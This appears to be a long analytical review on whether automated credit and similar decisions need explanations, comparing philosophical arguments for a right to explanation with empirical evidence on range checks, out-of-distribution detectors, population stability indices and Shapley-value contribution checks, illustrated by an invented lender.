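Buijsman admits that showing people contributions or counterfactuals usually improves their decisions little or not at all in experiments. He replies that the participants also can't predict what the system will do next, so they never understood it, and the results are weak evidence about what understanding would achieve. This is a fair point, but it leaves him with few studies that support him. In one, Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. People who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, even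 after its answers got worse. Buijsman also cites two studies in which explanations designed to make the answer easy to check reduced over-reliance.

Newer results suggest that explanations may merely persuade people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants were no better at catching mistakes. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources reduced over-reliance, as did inconsistencies in the wrong explanations.

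Warnings have no better record. The same paper describes a 400-participant trial of three ways to make people more careful. One highlighted the words for which a language model had high uncertainty, much as a flag would. All three reduced over-reliance in some set-ups but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Information the reader can verify seems to help. For the invented lender's reviewer, a flag on applicant D's income plus a payslip would probably be more useful than a fluent account of why the scorecard gave D a high score.

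### Correcting a decision and repairing a model

Buijsman's second argument is about what happens after a mistake. A person may object that the data were wrong, that something was missing or that the reasoning was bad. Disclosing the data is often enough for the first two objections, as in applicant C's case. But people can also accept every fact in the file and dispute what the lender concluded from it. Suppose all of an applicant's recent inquiries came from comparing offers for one mortgage. If the lender cites "recent inquiries", the applicant can dispute that reason, but only a full explanation would show whether the inquiries decided the refusal. A flag doesn't help the applicant object, because it goes to the lender.

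The cause of an error is sometimes easy to guess without an explanation, as it was when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the cars down. Buijsman thinks most errors are subtler and that explanations would allow more precise repairs, but he concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking. Even developers who know why a neural network erred can often do little except retrain it on different data. Researchers can now find and alter some of the internal components behind a behaviour, but the side effects are hard to predict. Buijsman's argument is much stronger for a scorecard, where a lender that deducts too many points for inquiries can change one number.

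### What institutions owe people

In Kafka's *The Trial*, the state arrests and executes Josef K. without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses his story to describe how people lose "informed self-advocacy" when they can't see how an institution works. This is the ability to state their wants and needs to decision-makers, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that this ability matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid.

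A flag would not provide it, even if the applicant received one. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence, but without such a father, would not have known what to do with it.

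Vredenburgh asks institutions to give people the rule, the main reasons for it, and an account of what people can generally do to satisfy it. Principal reasons fall short of this, because a lender that writes "recent inquiries" doesn't have to say why inquiries suggest a risk. But Vredenburgh doesn't require a full explanation of each decision, because a high-level description of the rules is usually enough. One of Vredenburgh's examples is an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year. A seasonal worker who knows that rule can see what went wrong without details of the calculation. A range check on yearly income would probably have passed many of these workers, because the amounts were ordinary.

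The high-level rules are hard to obtain from a complex model. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates the complex one, but also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful. Babic and Cohen's "bait and switch" objection applies here, since the simpler model's rules may not be the ones that produced the decision.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar is more concerned with citizens in general than with the person refused. Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power over others. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have a right to it, and the public must be able to find out whether both are true. If a town has a computer choose 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice, a constable who orders someone to pick up litter can't show any authority to do so. Lazar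 concludes that the attempt to grant that authority has failed.

On this view, an institution can often meet its duty by explaining the system as a whole. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules and data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the input could reverse a decision, and who is responsible. Neither a private letter with A's principal reasons nor a flag achieves this, although a public record of flags and their outcomes could help. Lazar also argues against relying on a good record alone. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tested model's success isn't luck. The argument about authority also seems to fit governments better than banks, which lend under a licence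 but don't act in the public's name.

Buijsman summarises Vaassen (2022) as arguing from autonomy that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Applicant A, for example, needs to know whether to pay down the credit cards or wait for the inquiries to age. Principal reasons identify the cards but not how much difference they made. A counterfactual that gives the required change would be enough for A's next application, so even on this argument the lender may not owe A the whole scorecard.

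Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no right to an explanation. According to a summary on their research group's site, MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, their reasons are that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose replacing the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. They distinguish the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that make the decision a good one. People often cannot know what moved a decision-maker, even when they made the decision themselves. An American appeals court reviewing a trial judge's ruling examines the reasons in the written opinion and does not try to discover what swayed the judge. Babic and colleagues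 want to treat models the same way. A patient low on the waiting list for a kidney should be told why that ranking is fair, given medical need and the chance of success, rather than which inputs an imitation of the model weighted.

Buijsman replies to the point about human judges that even imperfect explanations give other people something to assess, and that the practice of giving reasons probably survived because it improves decisions. The appeals court example partly supports him, since the court could not do its work without the opinion. A justification that is separate from the model's workings can also mislead, because a lender could give excellent reasons for refusing A when the model had relied on something forbidden. Babic and colleagues, like Krishnan, would look for that in the pattern of outcomes, which A can't see.

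Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, raises a more basic doubt about explaining opaque models after the fact. He compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody speaks, because no one can tell whether it is accurate. The comparison goes somewhat too far, since overseers can test an explanation's predictions, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest, though only for the inputs they try. Robbins also cites an experiment in which contributions based on Shapley values confused people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning.

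### Models that are their own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding this problem by using a model simple enough for people to follow. Robbins gives a toy example for loans, in which the model approves anyone who earns more than €5,000 a month, approves anyone who earns more than €3,000 and has no debt, and refuses everyone else. He notes that this would be a bad lending policy and that a real one would need many more branches. But any applicant could trace the rules that led to a refusal, and those rules would be a faithful explanation because they are the model itself.

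The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Buijsman cites four empirical studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that did not find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports an earlier study of the hotel reviews in which people working alone scored at most 62%, while a linear model, which adds up weighted features like points on a scorecard, scored about 87%. However, a linear model of text can have thousands of weights, so it can be hard to read even though its arithmetic is simple. Babic and colleagues support simple models for critical decisions but doubt that they can replace complex ones for images, free text or genetic data.

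Consumer credit suits simple models better because a few well-understood inputs can predict much of the outcome. At least two of Buijsman's four studies come from other fields, public policy and fraud detection, so a lender would have to measure the accuracy gap between simple and complex models on its own applicants. Suppose a complex model is right on 97% of 10,000 applications and a simple one on 96.5%. The simple model makes 50 more mistakes. If its clearer reasons help more than 50 additional applicants get a wrong refusal corrected, the lender ends up with fewer mistakes overall by using the less accurate model. If the gap is five points, the reasons would have to lead to more than 500 additional corrections.

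If the simple model is just as accurate, range and contribution checks save the lender very little work, since a full explanation takes almost none. The lender would still want a range check to catch typing errors like D's.

### Opaque help with explainable decisions

Buijsman does not want to ban opaque models. If one leads to better final results despite all these problems, he concedes, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He also thinks that an opaque model can satisfy the procedural arguments if a person can explain the final decision without referring to it. He gives three examples:

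- A system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor then decides from the test results and can explain the diagnosis by them alone.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a patient went on to further tests if either raised a concern.
- A health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

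The invented lender could easily adopt the insurer's arrangement. B and D would get their loans automatically, while A and C would go to a loan officer who doesn't see their scores. The officer might notice the stranger's payment in C's file, and either way could give C reasons that were really the officer's own. Explanations would protect the people the lender refuses, but nobody reviews or contests an approval, so D's typing error would get through. A range check would catch the error and protect the lender from a bad approval.

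It is expensive, though, because a person must assess every application that the model doesn't approve. It may also be less accurate. Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time, much less often than the better system, and a loan officer might be no better at predicting who will repay. The officer also isn't fully independent, because they know that the model did not approve the files they receive.

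### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of wrong decision is more common. If most are like D's, an overseer can concentrate on flagged cases and leave the others to the model. If most are like C's, giving applicants reasons may be the best chance of correcting them.

The two sides also make different assumptions about the burden of flags. The case for checks holds only if flags are rare enough, and right often enough, for reviewers to take each one seriously. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made less effort when they expected the machine to be right, and reviewers who mostly see benign flags may do the same. Flags also make people like B wait for their loans.

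Advocates of explanation expect the people affected to find many of the misses. This can work for refusals, but D has no reason to complain about being given a loan. Defenders of checks need some other method, such as the insurer's regular checks on claims it has paid automatically, and it is unclear how many misses such a method would find.

Better data could settle these disputes, but not the dispute over what a lender owes the people it refuses. Even if a check caught every wrong decision, the lender would have refused A correctly and told A nothing. A defender of checks can regard that as a success, but Vredenburgh can't, and even Babic and colleagues would say that the lender still owes A a justification.

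## Do wrong decisions come from unusual inputs?

A range check can stop wrong decisions only if those decisions tend to come from unusual inputs. Some do, because typing errors often produce strange values and a model has little basis for judging a kind of case that was missing from its training data. But models also make mistakes on ordinary cases and get many strange cases right. In published tests, the results depend heavily on how strange the unusual inputs are and on whether the testers count unusual inputs or mistakes.

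### Limits on single variables

The invented lender compares each value with the lowest and highest in its training data. One bad record can ruin these limits. If the training data had already contained an income with an extra zero, applicant D might have passed the check. Developers can protect against this by setting the limits slightly inside the extremes, but then the check will flag some sound cases.

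These flags add up across variables. Suppose a model has 40 independent variables, and 0.2% of sound cases lie outside the limits on each. A sound case passes every limit with probability 0.998⁴⁰, or 92.3%, so the check flags the other 7.7%. If 1% of sound cases lie outside the limits on each variable, it flags 33%. To keep the total at 1%, the lender would need limits on each variable that only one sound case in 4,000 breaches. The sample in the FDIC manual, about 2,750 accounts and applications, is too small to show where such limits lie. Real variables are correlated, so the same people often breach several limits at once, and the total in the first example would usually be below 7.7%.

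Simple limits do have one advantage over everything more elaborate, which is that the reviewer can see at once which value caused the flag.

### Distance from past cases

Limits on single variables miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance catches some of them, because it measures how far a case lies from the average while allowing for correlation. For two variables in standard units (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation r, the squared distance is:

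d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose income and total card limit have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant two standard deviations above average on both, at (2, 2), has a squared distance of (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 4.4. An applicant with the same income but a card limit two standard deviations below average, at (2, −2), has a squared distance of (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 40. Neither applicant's income or card limit is remarkable on its own, since under a normal distribution about one applicant in 22 is at least two standard deviations from the average. But if the two variables are jointly normal, 11% of applicants are at least as far out as the first applicant, and only about two in a billion are at least as far out as the second.

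Incomes have a long upper tail, so the "two in a billion" figure can't be taken literally. Luengo and Herrera (2025) note in *STOOD-X Methodology* that the usual version of this check for neural networks assumes normally distributed features. A single average can also mislead. If a lender serves only students and pensioners, a 45-year-old may be close to the average age but resemble none of its customers.

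Nearest-neighbour distance avoids both problems. The software finds the training cases most similar to the new one, perhaps the closest ten, and averages their distances from it. According to Luengo and Herrera, this requires no strong assumption about how the data are distributed. However, the developer must choose a scale for the variables, because income in euros would outweigh age in years unless both were standardised. The check also treats every variable as equally relevant unless someone weights them differently.

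Some flagged cases are harmless. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, point out that a case can be far from the training data on variables that are irrelevant to the outcome, while the model has plenty of evidence for its prediction. Their method uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to find the variables that matter, and measures distance only on those. On 61 data sets with artificial anomalies, it ranked best when the anomalies were unusual combinations of values or values beyond the observed range, but simpler methods did better when the anomalies were distorted values within that range.

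### The model's own uncertainty

Another approach uses the model's confidence, usually the highest probability it gives to any answer. A model that gives an applicant a 51% chance of repaying has much lower confidence than one that gives 99%. Using confidence as a range check assumes that it falls when the input is unfamiliar.

That assumption is false for many models. If a scorecard's points keep rising with income, the extra zero mistyped in D's income pushes the predicted chance of repayment towards 100%, making the model more confident. Neural networks can do the same, as the hospital tests below show.

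A model can have low confidence for two reasons. It may have seen too few similar cases, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or similar cases may have turned out differently in the past, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. More data reduces only the first kind. The second can occur even when the input is typical, as with an applicant who is typical of a group in which half repay and half default.

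### One case or a whole population

The checks so far judge one case at a time. Lenders also check whether their applicants as a group still resemble those in the training data. The standard measure is the population stability index. The lender divides a variable into bands, then compares the share of current applicants in each band with the share in the training data:

index = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

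If applicants used to be split evenly between two bands and the split is now 60/40, the index is 0.10 × ln(1.2) − 0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.04. By the usual rules of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has changed substantially.

These thresholds ignore the size of the sample. With ten bands, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 0.09 for 100 new applicants and about 0.001 for 10,000. Formal significance tests have a problem with large samples instead, where they detect shifts too small to matter.

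The index can't be used to assess a single applicant, because it is calculated only from the share of applicants in each band. If a software fault gave every applicant somebody else's income, each band's share would stay the same and the index for income would remain zero, although nearly every application would be wrong. One false income among 10,000 changes a band's share by a hundredth of a percentage point. A high index also isn't evidence that a particular applicant is unusual. After the shift to 60/40, every applicant still falls in a band that was well represented in the model's training data.

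The index also does not show why the shares have changed. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe a new credit provider that looks up everybody's file for marketing. Each person then has an additional inquiry on file, so a scorecard that counts inquiries rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's actual risk has changed. *CredWise* (2026), a study of real US-style consumer loan records, compares loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. It finds that the index for card utilisation rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, while the index for annual income stayed at or below 0.01. The study adds that this drift alone does not establish that the model had got worse.

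A model can also get worse while its inputs stay the same. If unemployment rises, people with the same files may default more often. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club. When the experiment altered the inputs, their stability index rose by as much as 1.84. When it altered only the relation between inputs and repayment, the monitors' readings did not change at all, and could not have, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. Lu and Ishwaran acknowledge the same limit for their own method and for other checks on inputs.

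Still, a group of cases can reveal a change that no single case would. In *TRUST-LAPSE*, Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) scored brain recordings one at a time, with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. They then compared the scores of 50 consecutive inputs with scores from the training data. Across brain recordings, sound and images, this drift check had an error below 20% on more than 90% of the streams.

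Testing cases in large batches can also cause false alarms. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the best method detected unfamiliar batches of tabular data almost perfectly once they contained 50 to 100 cases. But on one table it also flagged 35% of ordinary batches of 1,000 cases, and a competing method flagged all of them. With that many cases, the tests detect small flaws in the statistical model of the training data.

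### Counting mistakes instead of novelty

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), a paper for the 2023 AAAI conference, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, rather than by how well it detects unusual inputs. A few earlier researchers had reported both measures but treated them as separate problems. Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting unusual inputs serves as a stand-in for detecting errors.

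The study compared six monitors in 54 scenarios, using three collections of images, nine sets of unusual images for each collection, and two network designs. Of the nine sets, three showed new kinds of object, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the collection's images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

But first they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was easy because they knew which images were unusual. In the 18 scenarios with new kinds of object, its median detection rate for wrong predictions was below 93%, and the mistakes it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more in the scenarios with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions. For example, one network classified 94% of the original images correctly and 80% at the second level of brightness. A detector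 that rejected every image at that level would reject correct predictions for four in five of them.

The choice of standard also changed which monitor performed best. Outside-the-Box, the simplest kind of range check, sets limits on the network's internal features. It caught the largest share of mistakes but was not the best at detecting novel inputs. When the researchers set its limits without the training images that the network had got wrong, its detection rate rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss in precision (the share of rejected predictions that were wrong).

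The 7% figure probably understates the problem for a lender, because the figure depends on how many inputs are unusual. A network might be right on 94% of familiar inputs and wrong on every unusual one. If it receives 10,000 of each, it makes 600 mistakes on familiar inputs and 10,000 on unusual ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of its mistakes. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are unusual, it makes 594 mistakes on familiar inputs and 100 on unusual ones, and the same detector catches 14%. Loan applications are presumably closer to the second case most of the time.

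Some of the same researchers kept to this standard in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) supports the practical warning, citing several studies in which techniques tuned to detect novelty were generally worse at detecting failures.

### What a classifier never learned to notice

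Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that many popular detectors can't even identify novel inputs reliably, because they rely on a classifier that learned only what it needed to tell its own classes apart. The researchers, from New York University and the bank Capital One, published a shorter version as a position paper at the ICML conference.

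They divide the detectors into two families. One measures how far the classifier's internal features for an input are from those it produced in training. The other measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its known labels applies. Neither family tests whether the input comes from a different source. Training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

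In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance between its internal features could pick out dogs. The area under the curve was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

To test how well any detector based on a network's features could do, they then trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unusual images, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which unusual images will arrive. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, and an error of over 5% remained with the largest network they tried. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis check by more than ten percentage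 points on average, but the features that best exposed one kind of unusual image made the check worse on other kinds.

The uncertainty scores also did badly. The researchers tested 14 networks with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of the unusual images got through too. Familiar images could also get high uncertainty scores. For example, a photograph of several objects may fit several labels, which raises its score even though the network was trained on many such photographs.

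Some of these failures would not matter to an overseer who cares only about mistakes. In a test on text, the researchers trained a model to judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from one collection, and the uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the pairs from another, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and labels, so the model may well have answered many of those pairs correctly. If it did, passing them would be right by Guérin and colleagues' standard.

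Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- Combining distance with uncertainty helped on some sets of images and not on others.
- Training a network to be unsure about a sample of unusual images improved detection on most tests, but cost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on familiar objects in altered images.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the examples in that class resembled the unusual inputs that arrived later.
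- Measuring epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the training data grew, because the model became sure of itself everywhere.

Models that estimate how probable an input is under the training data have the same problem. An improbable input can still belong to the familiar population. Judging whether it comes from a different population also requires its probability under that alternative, which is usually unknown. In one experiment, researchers deliberately made such a model fit the familiar images worse, and its detection of unusual images improved.

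Their case is strongest for image networks, where the check relies on features that training selected. A lender can apply limits or nearest-neighbour distance directly to income and late payments, which remain available even if the model doesn't use them. Flawed tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) supports much of the argument but reports a benchmark whose "unusual" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the area under the curve from 0.326 to 0.911.

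Li and colleagues' criticism of uncertainty is much weaker when the goal is to catch mistakes, because a model's uncertainty about its answer is more relevant to whether the answer is wrong than to whether the input is unusual. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that large comparisons have repeatedly found simple confidence scores hard to beat once a classifier is well trained. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), rejecting cases with high total uncertainty worked best on two tabular datasets. Rejecting cases by epistemic uncertainty alone, the part that reflects unfamiliarity, worked less well. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), which tests text classifiers, rejecting cases by distance gave erratic results and sometimes lowered performance.

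The gains from using confidence can be small. For one method in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), confidence separated right from wrong predictions on tabular data with an area under the curve of 0.72. Rejecting the least confident 10% of cases left an error rate of 34.5% on the rest, and rejecting 20% left 33.4%. For the invented lender, this kind of check would work much like a cut-off band, which catches C's error but not D's.

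### Tests on patients and other tables

Hospital data resemble loan applications more than photographs do. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested range checks on two US databases of intensive-care patients, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers created unusual cases by taking patients from the other database, leaving a group of patients out of the training data, or multiplying one value in a patient's record by 10, 100 or 1,000.

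The table gives the area under the curve for three of the checks on eICU. Local outlier factor, which is related to nearest-neighbour distance, compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The other two checks use the same neural network.

| Unusual cases | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance in the network's features | The network's confidence |
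|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Patients of other ethnicities | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Patients aged 70 or under, after training on older ones | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The two distance checks identified patients from the other database almost perfectly but could hardly separate groups within one database. The corruption in the fourth row is the same as D's extra zero, and the local outlier factor detected it fairly well, while the network's confidence was useless. In the last row, the network's confidence scored far below 0.5, which means that the network was usually more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones. A transformer, a more recent network design, did better on the same test, scoring 0.71.

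In the second and third rows, the checks could not distinguish younger patients from older ones. This may not be a failure, because the results don't show that the model made more mistakes on younger patients. If its predictions were just as good for them, an overseer would not want the check to flag them.

Lu and Ishwaran note that researchers building artificial tests often shift some values and label every shifted case an anomaly, although many of these cases are still valid. In their simulation, with two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in each would push only about 14% of cases out of range. They therefore count a case as an anomaly only if a value leaves the range.

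Newer tests give no reason to expect much better results on slightly unusual cases. *CURE-OOD* (2026) examines models that predict patients' survival, under changes in how the medical data are acquired. Detectors designed for classifiers were often poor at distinguishing unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, and in some settings they rated the familiar patients as more unusual. These detectors treat a large output as a sign of confidence, but in a survival model it may just mean high risk.

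Wu, Hao and colleagues reported the most recent and most demanding of these tests in *CCD* (November 2026). They compared 17 detectors on 14 tables using TabPFN, a model that makes predictions by comparing each new row with a table of labelled examples. They wanted a detector to flag rows of a class missing from the examples but accept rows of a known class from a new source, such as a new seller on an online marketplace. A lender faces the same problem when it starts taking applications from a new city or broker.

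| Check | Area under the curve, familiar sources | Area under the curve, new sources | False alarm rate at 95% detection, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.68 | 0.57 | 68% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 64% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.79 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.87 | 0.82 | 50% |

To catch 95% of the rows from classes missing from the training data, the nearest-neighbour check had to flag 59% of the sound rows. The researchers' own method still flagged half of the sound rows. In a controlled comparison, 13 of 14 detectors rated ordinary rows from new sources as more unusual than ordinary rows from familiar ones. On one table, the model was less confident about known classes from new sources (median 51%) than about the missing class (76%), while its median confidence for known classes from familiar sources was 98%.

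Confidence and distance sometimes failed on different tables. On a table of dementia data, the model's confidence did much worse than chance, while nearest-neighbour distance reached about 0.85. This gives some support to the researchers' method, which combines the two. The method also borrows a technique that a lender could use with any check. The software leaves out one group of training cases and scores them as if they were new, which shows how unusual a sound case from a new source tends to look.

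### A test for a particular model

There is good evidence that range checks work when the input is badly wrong or comes from a different source. A distance check detects patients from another hospital, and even a limit on a single variable can catch an income with an extra zero. These checks take little effort to run, and a bank would be foolish not to use them.

Range checks have much weaker support as a general way to find wrong decisions. They do poorly on cases that are only slightly unusual, and even a perfect novelty detector misses every mistake on a familiar input. If few inputs are unusual, the large majority of mistakes may be on familiar ones. None of these experiments measured how many wrong loan decisions a range check catches, so a lender can't take its detection rate from the literature.

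The lender can measure whether wrong decisions come from unusual inputs. It should set the check and its threshold beforehand, then run the check on later applications that weren't used to build the model, preferably including some from a region or broker missing from the training data. The result will depend on what the lender counts as wrong. One default doesn't prove that an approval was a mistake, because about one in twenty applicants with a 5% risk will default even if the model is perfect. It makes more sense to compare predicted and actual default rates separately for flagged and unflagged loans. If the predictions are as accurate for the flagged loans as for the others, the flags don't help the lender find the model's mistakes.

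Data errors need a separate trial. The lender can put errors into correct applications, such as added zeros, swapped digits or another person's late payment, and count the cases in which the decision changes and the check raises a flag.

The check should also catch more wrong decisions than simpler methods that flag the same number of cases. Suppose 300 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers can handle 500 flags. Choosing 500 cases at random would catch about 15 of the wrong decisions, and rarely more than 23, so a range check that catches 20 hasn't been shown to beat chance. One that catches 60 is clearly better than chance, with a detection rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of about 4.5%, but the lender might catch more by reviewing the 500 cases with scores closest to the cut-off.

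Refused applicants have no repayments to compare, but the lender can have someone check a random sample of their files against the original documents and count how many of the errors the range check had flagged.

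## Does an unusually large contribution mean a wrong decision?

A range check can flag an applicant for a strange value that the model barely uses. A contribution check avoids this, because a value makes a large contribution only if it moves the score. Contributions might therefore be a better guide to wrong decisions. Good evidence shows that they help people find faults that affect many decisions, but there is hardly any evidence that they help people find single wrong decisions. Whether the check flags an applicant also depends partly on choices the analyst makes before looking at any applicant.

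### From points to Shapley values

On the invented lender's scorecard, a contribution is the applicant's points on one line minus the average applicant's points on that line. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule for linear models with independent inputs. Input i contributes aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where aᵢ is its weight, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the average value.

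The rule works because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. In a model made of decision trees, a late payment might cost one applicant 10 points and another 50, depending on the rest of the file. The Shapley value of input i averages over these possibilities:

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out i, and p is the number of inputs. The term v(T) is the average prediction with the inputs in T fixed at the applicant's values, minus the average prediction for everyone. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. The contributions add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction.

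Suppose a model lowers the score by 10 for many recent inquiries alone, by 10 for high card utilisation alone, and by 60 for both together. There are two orders in which to add them:

| Order | Inquiries | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries first | −10 | −50 |
| Utilisation first | −50 | −10 |
| Shapley value (average) | −30 | −30 |

If nothing else contributes, the dominance share is 50%, the lowest possible with two contributions. A reviewer who sees two equal figures would not suspect that 40 of the 60 points come from the combination, which may have been rare in the training data.

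*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) offers a remedy: interaction values, which separate the effect of each input alone from the joint effect of each pair. Here, the values are −10 for each of the two inputs alone and −40 for the pair. If the lender counts the pair as a separate item, the largest share is 40/60, or 67%, and a 50% threshold flags the case. But five inputs already make ten pairs, and a hospital model in the same paper has 2,185 inputs, which make about 2.4 million pairs.

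The dominance share also depends on how the contributions are calculated. An older shortcut for decision trees uses only the order of the tree's splits. If the tree splits on inquiries first, inquiries get −10 and utilisation gets −50, a dominance share of 83%. Lundberg and colleagues object that the credit then depends on where a split sits in the tree, and they provide an algorithm that quickly calculates exact Shapley values for tree models. For many other models, analysts estimate the values by sampling, so a case near the threshold may raise a flag in one run and pass in the next. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of such methods on tabular data, found that no method did best in every setting and warns against choosing one by reputation.

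### Choices that decide whether a flag appears

Changing the reference case from the average applicant to one who barely passes was enough to flag applicant C. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that most of these methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, not what would happen if someone changed an input.

When inputs are correlated, the dominance share also depends on which version of the Shapley value is used. Suppose a model uses only income, and income has a correlation of 0.8 with total card limit. An applicant is two standard deviations above average on both, and the model's output, in the same units, is 2 above its average. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing inputs from random applicants. Income then contributes 2 and card limit contributes 0, a dominance share of 100%. Another version averages over people who share the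 applicant's known values. Because people with high card limits tend to have high incomes, card limit then contributes 0.8 and income 1.2, a share of 60%. Both calculations are correct. The first describes how the model uses its inputs, while the second assigns a contribution to a variable the model ignores, because that variable helps predict the output. Lundberg and colleagues' software offers both kinds of calculation.

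How the lender groups variables can have a larger effect. Applicant B's income contributes +60 out of a total of 80, so the dominance share is 75%. If the lender recorded the same income under two variables, perhaps salary and other earnings, they might contribute +30 each. The share would then be 37.5%, and B would pass. Conversely, if the lender combined card utilisation and recent inquiries into one variable, applicant A's −35 and −20 would become −55, and the share would rise from 44% to 69%. The check would then flag A's refusal, even though the refusal was right. The lender also can't carry a threshold over from one model to another, because the lowest possible share is 20% with five inputs and 2.5% with forty.

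The dominance share ignores size as well. An applicant with contributions of −3 and +1, and zeros elsewhere, scores 658 and has a share of 75%, the same as B, despite being almost identical to the average applicant. The lender could also require the largest contribution to exceed some number of points, but it would then have another threshold to set. It could instead set the cutoff for the share at the level that only the highest 1% of past decisions exceeded. That would make the reviewers' workload predictable, but it would flag about 1% of similar future decisions whether 5% of them were wrong or none were.

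The last choice is which past decisions to compare with. A share of 75% is unusual among all applicants but may be ordinary among very high earners, for whom income counts most. Comparing only with high earners might therefore remove the benign flag on B, but it might also remove the flag on D, because the extra zero in D's income puts D in the same group. If most real high earners have good payment records, D's pattern of four below-average marks and an enormous income would still stand out, even though D's share is lower than B's.

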